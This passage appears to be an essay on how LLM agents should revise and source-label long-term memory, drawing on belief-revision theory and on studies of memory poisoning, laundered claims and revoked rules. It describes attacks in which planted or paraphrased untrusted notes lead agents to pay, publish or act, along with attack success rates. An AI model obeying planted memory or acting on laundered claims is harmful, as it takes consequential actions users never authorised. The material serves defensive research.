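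One of those postulates is Success, so the tests also confirm that Kumiho accepts whatever new information it is given in a revision. If the agent passes it a false address, the false address becomes the current version. Kumiho keeps the old version, so someone who notices the mistake can move the label back, a considerable advantage over a system that overwrites. But the revision step doesn't compare the sources of the two versions.

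Kumiho also can't resolve the case of Mara's dentist by itself. When it gives up a belief, it looks for versions that contain that belief explicitly. No version contains the conjunction of "Mara lives in Oslo" and "Mara can walk to her dentist", because the two parts are in separate notes, so the system would find nothing to remove. Park accepts this limit to avoid working out the consequences of everything in memory. That concern is reasonable, since Almeida and Casals note that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. A designer could still check for conflicts within a small group of notes, such as those about where Mara lives.

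Park considers three ways to rank beliefs by entrenchment, or how hard they should be to overturn, but doesn't construct a ranking. Ranking by recency overvalues new beliefs, whatever the evidence for them. Ranking a belief by how many others depend on it overvalues well-connected beliefs, even if the connections are weak. Ranking by a language model's confidence scores is only as good as the model's judgement. Park suggests that the right measure may depend on the kind of belief: recency for preferences, the number of supporting sources for facts, and confidence for the agent's own inferences.

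Using recency to settle preferences and the number of sources to settle facts is a good idea when the sources are equally trustworthy, but risky otherwise. A marketing page the agent read this morning would outrank a preference Mara stated last week, and an attacker could get a false claim accepted as fact by supplying more sources. An agent could instead compare source tiers first and use Park's measures only within a tier. Mara's latest statement of a preference would then replace her earlier one, but no web page could replace either statement. Every note would still have a definite place in one ranking, as the postulates require.

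### Turning silence into a belief

Even a good ranking protects only what the agent already believes. Minimality puts every sentence the agent doesn't believe at the bottom, with rank 0. If the agent has no view on a new subject, such as whether it may pay a supplier's invoices without asking, then both "I may" and "I may not" have rank 0. In standard revision, the ranking then offers no protection against a claim either way, even one from the lowest tier.

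To resist such a claim, the agent needs a belief that conflicts with it. An obvious candidate is "Mara has given no such instruction". The agent can be very sure of this, because an instruction to the agent has to reach it, and the software records what Mara types. Suppose one user in twenty gives an instruction like this, and the record misses one instruction in 10,000. If the record contains none, the odds that Mara gave one are about 1 to 190,000.

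The belief that Mara has given no instruction isn't enough by itself to stop the agent from paying. An email might say only that she *wants* the invoices paid, which could be true even if she never told the agent. So the agent also needs a rule from its designers that it may pay without asking only if Mara has instructed it to. Together, the belief and the rule imply that it may not pay without asking. If the record and the rule both have tier 5, so does this conclusion, and a supplier's tier 2 email can't overturn it. If the email is right about what Mara wants, she can give the instruction herself. That changes the record, and the agent no longer believes that she has given no instruction.

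An agent can't store a separate denial for every sentence it might read, but only a limited number of kinds of action need permission, such as paying, forwarding, sharing and deleting. The agent can keep one rule for each kind and check the record when the question comes up. If the record shows no permission, the agent can conclude that the user hasn't given it.

Silence about facts is much weaker evidence. Suppose one user in ten is allergic to penicillin, and 30% of allergic users would have mentioned it to their agent by now. If Mara hasn't mentioned an allergy, the probability that she has one falls only from 10% to about 7%. An agent that recorded her silence as "Mara has no allergies", and put that in the high tier of its record, would reject her doctor's letter. The record supports only "Mara has not mentioned an allergy", which doesn't conflict with the letter.

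For facts, then, the agent has to stay undecided when it has only low-tier claims to go on. It can do this by storing each claim as a report, along with its source. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a memory that stores third-party statements as claims instead of facts, with no other defence. In 42 trials based on 14 false claims, the agent never asserted one as true. The test was small, but it suggests that an agent can remember a report without believing it.

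Preferences fall in between. Mara probably likes some brands of drinks more than others, but she has probably never told her agent which. If the agent assumed she had no preferences until she stated them, it would be wrong, and it couldn't learn anything from her shopping. But it can require her own word before it lets a brand name from a web page affect what it buys, as it does before paying an invoice.

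### When should Mara's word come first?

If Mara tells her agent to stop paying a supplier, that instruction itself withdraws her permission, so no document can show otherwise. She can be wrong about what she likes, but nobody who writes to her agent is likely to know better. On some other subjects, she is only repeating a record, perhaps from memory.

| Subject | What should rank highest | Reason |
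|---|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions | Mara's latest statement | Her statement creates or withdraws them |
| Tastes and plans | Mara's latest statement | She is best placed to know, and they change |
| Where she lives | Mara's latest statement | Other people's records are often out of date |
| When her passport expires | A scan of the passport | She learned the date from the passport |
| Whether an invoice was paid | The bank's record | She may have forgotten, or the payment may have failed |
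| Whether she is allergic to penicillin | A test result, then her clinic | She may be repeating an old misdiagnosis |

Suppose Mara says her passport is valid until 2028, but the scan in her files shows 2027. An agent that always believed her over other sources would let her book a trip she can't take. The source-tier ranking can handle this because each tier applies to the agent's trust in a source on a particular subject. "Mara is right about what she wants" can have tier 4, while "Mara is right about the dates on her documents" has tier 2.

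If Mara says she is allergic to penicillin but an allergy test is negative, the agent can believe the test and still mention both to her doctor, since the precaution has little downside.

Her wording can lower the rank of what she says. If she writes "I think it runs out in 2028", she is telling the agent not to rely on her. This is a sensible use of Singh's rule that wording may reduce trust but not increase it. The memory system in *Utility Under Attack* has a similar rule for channels, under which whoever writes a note may give it a trust level lower than their own but not higher.

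All of this assumes that Mara is the person typing. The software records only that the words came from her account, and they might come from her partner, a child with her tablet or a thief. The danger is greatest for the instructions on which her word would otherwise be final. Suppose someone else is using the account in one session out of 1,000. Suppose also that Mara gives a new payment instruction in one session out of 1,000, and that an intruder would do so half the time. When such an instruction appears, the probability that it came from Mara is

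(0.999 × 0.001) / (0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

With the costs assumed earlier, the agent needs to be about 99.5% sure that Mara sent an instruction before it pays a supplier without asking. It should not act on this instruction yet, even though it came through the most trusted channel for instructions. If the agent first requires a fingerprint check, which Mara always passes and an intruder passes one time in 1,000, a pass raises the probability to about 99.95%. A remark about liking green tea needs no such check, because an intruder has little reason to fake it.

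## What should happen when a claim's source is forgotten or withdrawn?

Ranking beliefs by source works only while the agent knows where each belief came from. Michaelian observed that people tend to lose track of this. Most of us, for example, are sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia but don't remember who told us. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) reports experimental findings that people often keep a belief even after the original evidence for it has been discredited.

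The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended this habit in 1986. He argued that a mind has limited room, and that people shouldn't clutter it with a record of why they came to believe each thing. In a passage Doyle quotes, he says they may go on believing something "in the absence of a special reason not to".

Critics object that this is too lenient toward beliefs formed for bad reasons. Suppose a horoscope convinces someone that a colleague is dishonest, and a year later she remembers the conclusion but not the horoscope. Her belief was unjustified when she formed it, and it would be odd if forgetting the horoscope made it justified.

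A little arithmetic shows what forgetting does to an agent. In the earlier example, the doctor's letter raised the probability that Mara is allergic to penicillin to 0.94, while the unrelated web page raised it only to 0.18. Suppose her agent has the note "Mara is allergic to penicillin" but has lost the source, and the two documents are equally likely to have produced it. The agent should then average over them:

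½ × 0.94 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.56

If the note came from the web page, forgetting has tripled the probability of the allergy, although the agent has learned nothing about Mara. If it came from the letter, the agent has lost most of a good reason to believe in the allergy. The figure of 0.56 is the best estimate the agent can make from what it has left, so Harman is right that it needn't drop the belief, but the critics are right that forgetting hasn't improved the evidence. The averaging also helps an attacker, because the agent gives a planted claim that has lost its label some of the credibility of the honest ones.

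### Keeping reasons or keeping beliefs

This disagreement has a counterpart in the theory of belief revision. On a *foundations* theory, an agent keeps a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. On a *coherence* theory, the agent keeps a belief, whatever its history, until it conflicts with something else. Gärdenfors compares the two in *The dynamics of belief systems* (2011), an essay that first appeared in 1990, and prefers coherence. The standard coherence theory is the AGM model, and the standard example of a foundations theory is the truth maintenance system, a kind of program Doyle introduced in 1979.

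A truth maintenance system stores reasons alongside beliefs. Each reason lists what the agent must believe, what it must not believe, and what follows. For claim A, the reasons might look like this:

| The agent must believe | The agent must not believe | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The letter lists penicillin; the letter is about Mara | The clinic has withdrawn the letter | Mara is allergic to penicillin |
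| Mara is allergic to penicillin | (nothing) | Medical forms should rule out penicillin |

If the clinic withdraws the letter, the first reason fails and the allergy goes, and the rule about medical forms goes with it. If a skin test has meanwhile supplied a second reason for the allergy, both beliefs stay. The system also requires every chain of reasons to start somewhere outside itself. If the agent copied the allergy from the letter to a medical form, it can't keep believing in the allergy because of the form after the letter has gone. (Despite its name, a truth maintenance system doesn't check whether beliefs are true, or even consistent. Some other part of the program has to tell it that two beliefs conflict.)

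Gärdenfors's main objection, as Doyle quotes him, is that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He also argues that people rarely have to withdraw a justification, so most of their beliefs will stay justified as long as they don't adopt new ones without justification.

That condition is reasonable for a careful person but not for an agent that reads strangers' documents. Such an agent may never have had a justification for some of its beliefs, and without a record of sources nobody can find out which ones.

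Doyle replies that the coherence approach takes no less work. When all the reasons are simple, with nothing in the "must not believe" column, updating the beliefs takes time that grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Revising by an entrenchment ranking can take time that grows exponentially, and somebody also has to keep the ranking up to date. Gärdenfors had pointed out that a ranking can serve in place of reasons. For example, if Oscar wears his hat only because it is raining, the right ranking will make an agent that stops believing it is raining also stop believing that Oscar is wearing his hat. But this works only if someone has correctly ranked sentences such as "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat", and it is much easier to write down that Oscar wears the hat because of the rain.

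Doyle also shows how to write Harman's principle as a reason. The "must believe" column is empty, the "must not believe" column contains "someone has directly challenged p", and the conclusion is p. An agent with a reason like this for each belief will keep every belief that nobody has directly challenged. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved the two kinds of theory mathematically equivalent. But a designer still has to choose what the agent stores. An agent that has stored only "Mara is allergic to penicillin" can't later work out which letter the claim came from.

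### Cleopatra's children

The AGM model has a postulate about giving up a belief and then getting it back. It is called Recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

If the agent gives up a belief and later accepts it again, the agent regains everything it believed at the start. This seems harmless when someone stops believing there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds the dollar.

In Hansson's counterexample to Recovery, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader believes that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter because she read it in a book. A knowledgeable friend tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Then she learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. She should now believe only that, but under Recovery she also goes back to believing in the son and the daughter, even though her only source for them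 is the novel.

The fault lies in what she kept. Let p be "Cleopatra had a child" and q be "Cleopatra had a son". Recovery requires q to follow once she adds p back, and by ordinary logic this is possible only if

(p → q) ∈ K ÷ p

So when she gave up the belief that Cleopatra had children, she must have kept the belief that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son. Her only ground for that was the novel. AGM keeps this conditional because the model is designed to give up as little as possible and doesn't record that the conditional had no support of its own.

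The same mistake could hurt Mara. Suppose her agent has never seen the doctor's letter, and believes she is allergic to penicillin and latex only because a scanned hospital form lists both. The hospital writes that the form belongs to another patient, and the agent stops believing that Mara has any allergies. A month later, her new dentist's office asks her to bring details of "the allergy you mentioned". An agent that obeys Recovery would go back to believing she is allergic to both, and might send the dentist another patient's medical history. Her agent should conclude only that she has some allergy, and ask her which.

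An agent avoids this if it revises its stored notes, as in the case of Mara's dentist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a set of notes a *belief base*. Beliefs that merely follow from the notes disappear when the agent removes the notes that support them, so Recovery fails, which is the right result.

An agent can't tell from a belief base alone which notes to remove. If it stored "Mara is allergic to latex" as a bare fact, the hospital's message about a form gives it no reason to remove that note, because the message doesn't mention latex. The agent also needs a link to the form from each note based on it. The encyclopedia accordingly warns against equating belief bases with a foundations theory.

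How the agent should use that link depends on what happened to the document. The hospital's message removes a reason to believe in the allergies but isn't evidence against them, so the probability should return to where it was before the form. If the clinic instead writes that Mara's test was negative, that is new evidence, and the probability should fall below its starting point. If Mara deletes an email to free up space, the deletion isn't evidence about whether the email was right.

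### How a claim loses its origin

An agent can lose track of a claim's source even when nobody has withdrawn or deleted it. When the agent summarises a web page in its own words, the summary may look like its own note. When a trusted tool repeats text from an untrusted page, the text may be attributed to the tool. When several planted documents agree, an agent that counts supporters may mistake their agreement for confirmation. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, by Yedidel Louck, calls all of these laundering.

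Louck's defence tracks where text came from rather than trying to detect laundered text. When a note enters memory, ordinary software labels it with the channel it came from, and no later rewording can raise that label. Anything the agent writes, such as a summary, gets the label of its least trusted source. So does the output of a tool that worked on untrusted text, even if the tool itself is trusted.

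The labels matter when the agent is about to do something consequential, such as paying a bill, changing a setting or sending data. If an important detail, such as the payee, comes from an untrusted note, the agent may go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user freshly authorises that exact action. Each authorisation works once and covers a particular payee and amount, so nobody can get Mara's approval for one payment and then substitute another.

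Louck states three theorems about a small model of such a memory, with three slots for notes and at most two sessions, and had a computer check every state the model can reach:

- If a defence decides from a note's content, or from a link that rewording can erase, then some sequence of steps leads from an untrusted note to a forbidden action. The shortest example is to write the note, paraphrase it and act.
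- If the software doesn't record the origin when the note is written, a forbidden action is again reachable.
- If the software does record it, and only the two exceptions above can license an action, no forbidden action occurs in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

A further computer check showed that no single step can take the model from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of notes or sessions.

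All of this depends on the labels being right from the start. The software must identify each channel by something an outsider can't fake, such as an authenticated connection, and never by anything written in the text. Even then, software that labels by channel would record a request from one of Microsoft's summary buttons as the user's own words.

Louck tested the rule on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table's first two columns of figures show how often an attack led to a consequential action. The last column shows how often the agent carried out a legitimate action that was based on an untrusted source and had no confirmation.

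| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Unconfirmed action without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judge the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Trace what each note came from | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Control information within a session, trusting stored memory | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Bind trust to the recorded origin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Judging the content stopped every direct attack but had no effect on laundered ones, which succeeded 68% of the time with or without it. Tracing links, the approach of *MemLineage*, resisted staged agreement but failed when a summary or a tool broke the link. Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed, so Louck's rule didn't reach zero successful attacks by blocking everything. Louck's rule also stopped all 1,152 attempts with four attacks that other researchers had published. Those attacks succeeded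 38.2% of the time on an undefended agent.

The zeros are less surprising than they look, because the rule forbids exactly what the test counts as a successful attack, and the test gives the software correct labels. Louck also built the tested versions of the rival defences. I therefore put more weight on the tests in which trusted sources misbehave. When the rule required two sources, one compromised source never got an attack through. Two compromised sources succeeded 67% of the time, unless they belonged to the same organisation and the software counted them as one.

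Mara's agent would still have to ask her about the supplier's invoices, because it is hard to think of two independent trusted sources that could confirm what she wants.

The rule helps much less with claims that lead to no action. Louck reports that untrusted notes still biased the models' answers under every defence, including this one, and proposes only to show the source alongside. If Mara asks which painkillers or antibiotics she can take, a false allergy note may shape the reply without any payment or change of settings to trigger a check. An agent could also assemble a payee's details from several untrusted fragments, and the software might not detect where the result came from.

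When labels can only go down, a user's own remarks can end up with too low a label. If the agent sums up Mara's day in one note, and the day included a stranger's web page, her remarks get the page's lower label. The agent can prevent this by writing a separate note for each claim.

### Withdrawn but still in memory

Recording where a claim came from doesn't help if the claim was trustworthy when the agent stored it but has since lapsed. Suppose Mara did tell her agent in spring to pay one supplier without asking, then told it in autumn to check with her first. Both notes came from her, so both carry the highest label for instructions.

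Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested what happens to entries like the spring note. Many memory systems use *soft revocation*, which marks an outdated entry as invalid but keeps it for the record. The researchers loaded five systems with a revoked rule that permitted something harmful and a newer rule that forbade it, then asked agents running on nine models an ordinary question. Most of the nine scenarios were about company policies, such as how many people must approve a software release, but they have the same structure as the case of Mara's invoices.

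The five systems failed in different ways. When the researchers supplied the revocation in plain text, as an agent would normally receive it, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee recorded it in none of the nine scenarios. Zep recorded it in six, but didn't pass that information on to the application. Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, recorded it in four.

Even marking a rule correctly as revoked may have no effect. Graphiti still returned the old rule every time and ranked it above the new one, and so did Mem0 with its default filter switched off. Agents using these two set-ups took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. An instruction to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, which makes sense because nothing in the retrieved text showed which fact was superseded. A filter that removed revoked entries before they reached the model reduced the rate to zero.

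Susceptibility varied by model, but not in the expected direction. The most susceptible model, at 60%, and the least susceptible, at 15%, were both small and fast. A model cannot work out which of two undated rules is in force, however much it reasons.

For systems that hide or lack the mark, Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictory entries and withholds the older one. An early version guessed which entry was older from their positions in the search results. On one system, it withheld the current rule every time and kept the revoked one, so the rate of harmful actions rose from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both entries and reports the conflict when it can't tell which is older. That seems right for Mara's agent too, which can then ask her.

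A filter removes the revoked entry but not what the agent has concluded from it. In a further experiment on Graphiti, the researchers took the runs in which an agent had acted on the revoked rule and wrote the agent's decision into memory. New agents then worked on related tasks with the filter on. They made the harmful choice 72% of the time in the first task and 83% in the third, because the decision was now a separate, current entry. When Graphiti's own process selected what to keep, it discarded most of these decisions, and the rates were 8% and 13%.

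An agent that logs "paid the supplier without asking, as usual" could therefore keep a permission in memory after Mara has withdrawn it. Adding a second agent doesn't protect against this if it reads the same memory. When one agent chose the harmful action, a reviewer given a separately worded question also chose it in 96% of cases.

### Conclusions that outlive their reasons

The agent therefore has to find the beliefs that depended on a withdrawn one. Truth maintenance systems do this, and two studies from late 2026 adapt the idea to language models.

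Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied an assistant that publishes software, datasets and similar items after checking that they are sound. In one example, a library passes its check in session 1 because it uses a sound component, whose soundness depends on a valid signing key. In session 23, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. In session 29, the user asks the assistant to publish the library. The assistant's memory correctly records that the library passed, but neither that record nor the request mentions the key.

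With a memory of separate facts, the assistant made almost no mistakes on items that had themselves failed. But it published 55% of the faulty items when the cause was one step back, and 71% when it was three or more steps back. A more careful model couldn't have done much better without checking again, because if the memory system retrieves nothing about a revoked key, the model receives the same text as it would if the key were still valid.

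The proposed remedy, Tether, adds one field to each record of a passed check, listing what the result depends on. The model fills in this field when it writes the record, since the reasons are usually available then. Before the assistant reads a result later, ordinary code follows these links through the entire memory. If anything the result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the code shows the result as unsettled rather than false, because losing a reason for a claim isn't evidence against it.

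The next table covers items whose cause of failure lay elsewhere, except that the last column counts checks on all items.

| Memory | Faulty items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None; check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, but distrust all earlier results after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
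| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe mainly because the assistant hardly relied on them and rechecked most items. Distrusting everything after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed about a third more checks. For Mara, that would mean reconfirming her address, allergies and taste in hotels each time one email turned out to be wrong.

Tether depends on the model noticing the reasons. When the user stated them in a different session from the check, the share of faulty items published rose from 0.6% to 9.4% or 22.1%, depending on which session came first. The assistant published 1 of 370 faulty items when the recorded chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker model that did both the writing and the acting published 30% of faulty items even when the reasons and results arrived together. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent with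 incomplete links should still check everything if even one mistake would be unacceptable.

Their test also made every dependency explicit, as in software records, but people seldom spell these out. Mara is unlikely to write "this dentist is convenient because I live in Oslo", so her agent would have to infer the connection.

In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to infer such links. In their example, an agent believes that its user is free on Friday afternoon and plans a review meeting for three o'clock. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. Nothing contradicts the belief that a three o'clock review is feasible, but the agent no longer has a reason to hold it.

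Their system, StateGraph, looks for pairs of beliefs that might be connected, then asks a model whether the second would survive if the first were no longer true and everything else stayed the same. If it wouldn't, the link is strict. If the second belief would become doubtful, or would still stand only because of other support, the link is weak. What happens when the first belief fails depends on the link and on whether the second has other support:

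| Link | Other support | What happens to the second belief |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | The agent stops relying on it |
| Strict | Some | The agent keeps it, on the remaining support |
| Weak | None | The agent marks it as uncertain |
| Weak | Some | The agent keeps it |

Suppose Mara's agent has been sending her parcels to Lisbon because of claim B, and the sender of that message then writes that it was about another Mara. The agent should stop sending her parcels there. But if Mara has also typed "please send this one to Lisbon, I'm visiting a friend", that parcel should still go to Lisbon. When the researchers removed the check for whether a belief had other support, the rate of needless revisions rose from 5.2% to 21.0%.

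The researchers scored each system from 0 to 100 on whether it revised the beliefs that needed it and left others alone. For beliefs one step from the change, StateGraph scored 82.7 and CUPMem, the best existing memory system they compared it with, scored 75.8. At three or more steps, StateGraph scored 75.1 and CUPMem 49.1. These results are much less reliable than Tether's because they come from a single model and 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, only ten of which had three or more steps. The team also ran no significance tests and didn't record how many runs it had done. StateGraph's search for possible links found only 62.5% of the real ones, which suggests that inferring people's unstated reasons is still hard.

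### What it costs to keep reasons

Gärdenfors thought that the burden of tracking sources far outweighed the benefit, and some measurements of that burden are now available. In Tether, each link took about 80 bytes, and the links made up 11% of the store in total. The model that wrote the memory processed 21% more text, and following the links took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. StateGraph, which has to work out the links, used 12,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 92 seconds per case, compared with 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds for simple retrieval.

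Recording a reason that is already visible takes much less work than reconstructing one. An agent should always record a note's source and any stated dependencies. It can reserve the work of inferring unstated dependencies for beliefs that could lead to a payment or a medical decision.

Harman's worry about clutter applies more to a model's context window than to its storage, because software, unlike people, can store its reasons where they take up no attention. Tether does this by keeping the links out of the context window. When the researchers showed the assistant the records behind each result instead, it read 55% more text and published 2.6% of the faulty items, up from 0.3%.

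Naming the source in a note also reduces Mara's privacy, because the note still shows that she had a letter from a particular clinic after she deletes the letter. She should be able to delete the record of the source too. If she wants the agent to keep the belief, she can confirm it herself, and the agent can then rely on her word instead of the letter.

### Old notes with no source

Many existing memories contain notes with no source label. Deleting them all would lose a lot of true information. Under Doyle's version of Harman's principle, the agent would instead keep each note until something challenges it. Whether that is safe depends on the kind of note.

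Suppose an agent has 500 old notes without sources. 490 came from Mara's own words, and 10, all false, came from strangers' documents. The average note is then 98% likely to be hers. But suppose 20 of the notes are permissions, and 5 of those are false because permissions are what attackers most want to plant. A permission is then only 75% likely to have come from her, while any other note is about 99% likely. The agent can still use an unsourced note about her favourite tea, but 75% is well below the 99.5% it needed before paying a supplier without asking.

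The agent can also look for evidence that supports the claim now. If Mara's files contain a doctor's letter that lists a penicillin allergy, the agent can attach the letter to its unlabelled allergy note, whether or not the note came from that letter. The agent's own notes still don't count as sources, and it should also search for evidence against the allergy, such as a negative test.

If the search finds nothing, the agent should treat an unlabelled permission as no permission, and it can ask Mara when the supplier's next invoice arrives. It can keep following an unlabelled allergy note until it has asked the clinic, since the precaution is little trouble for her.
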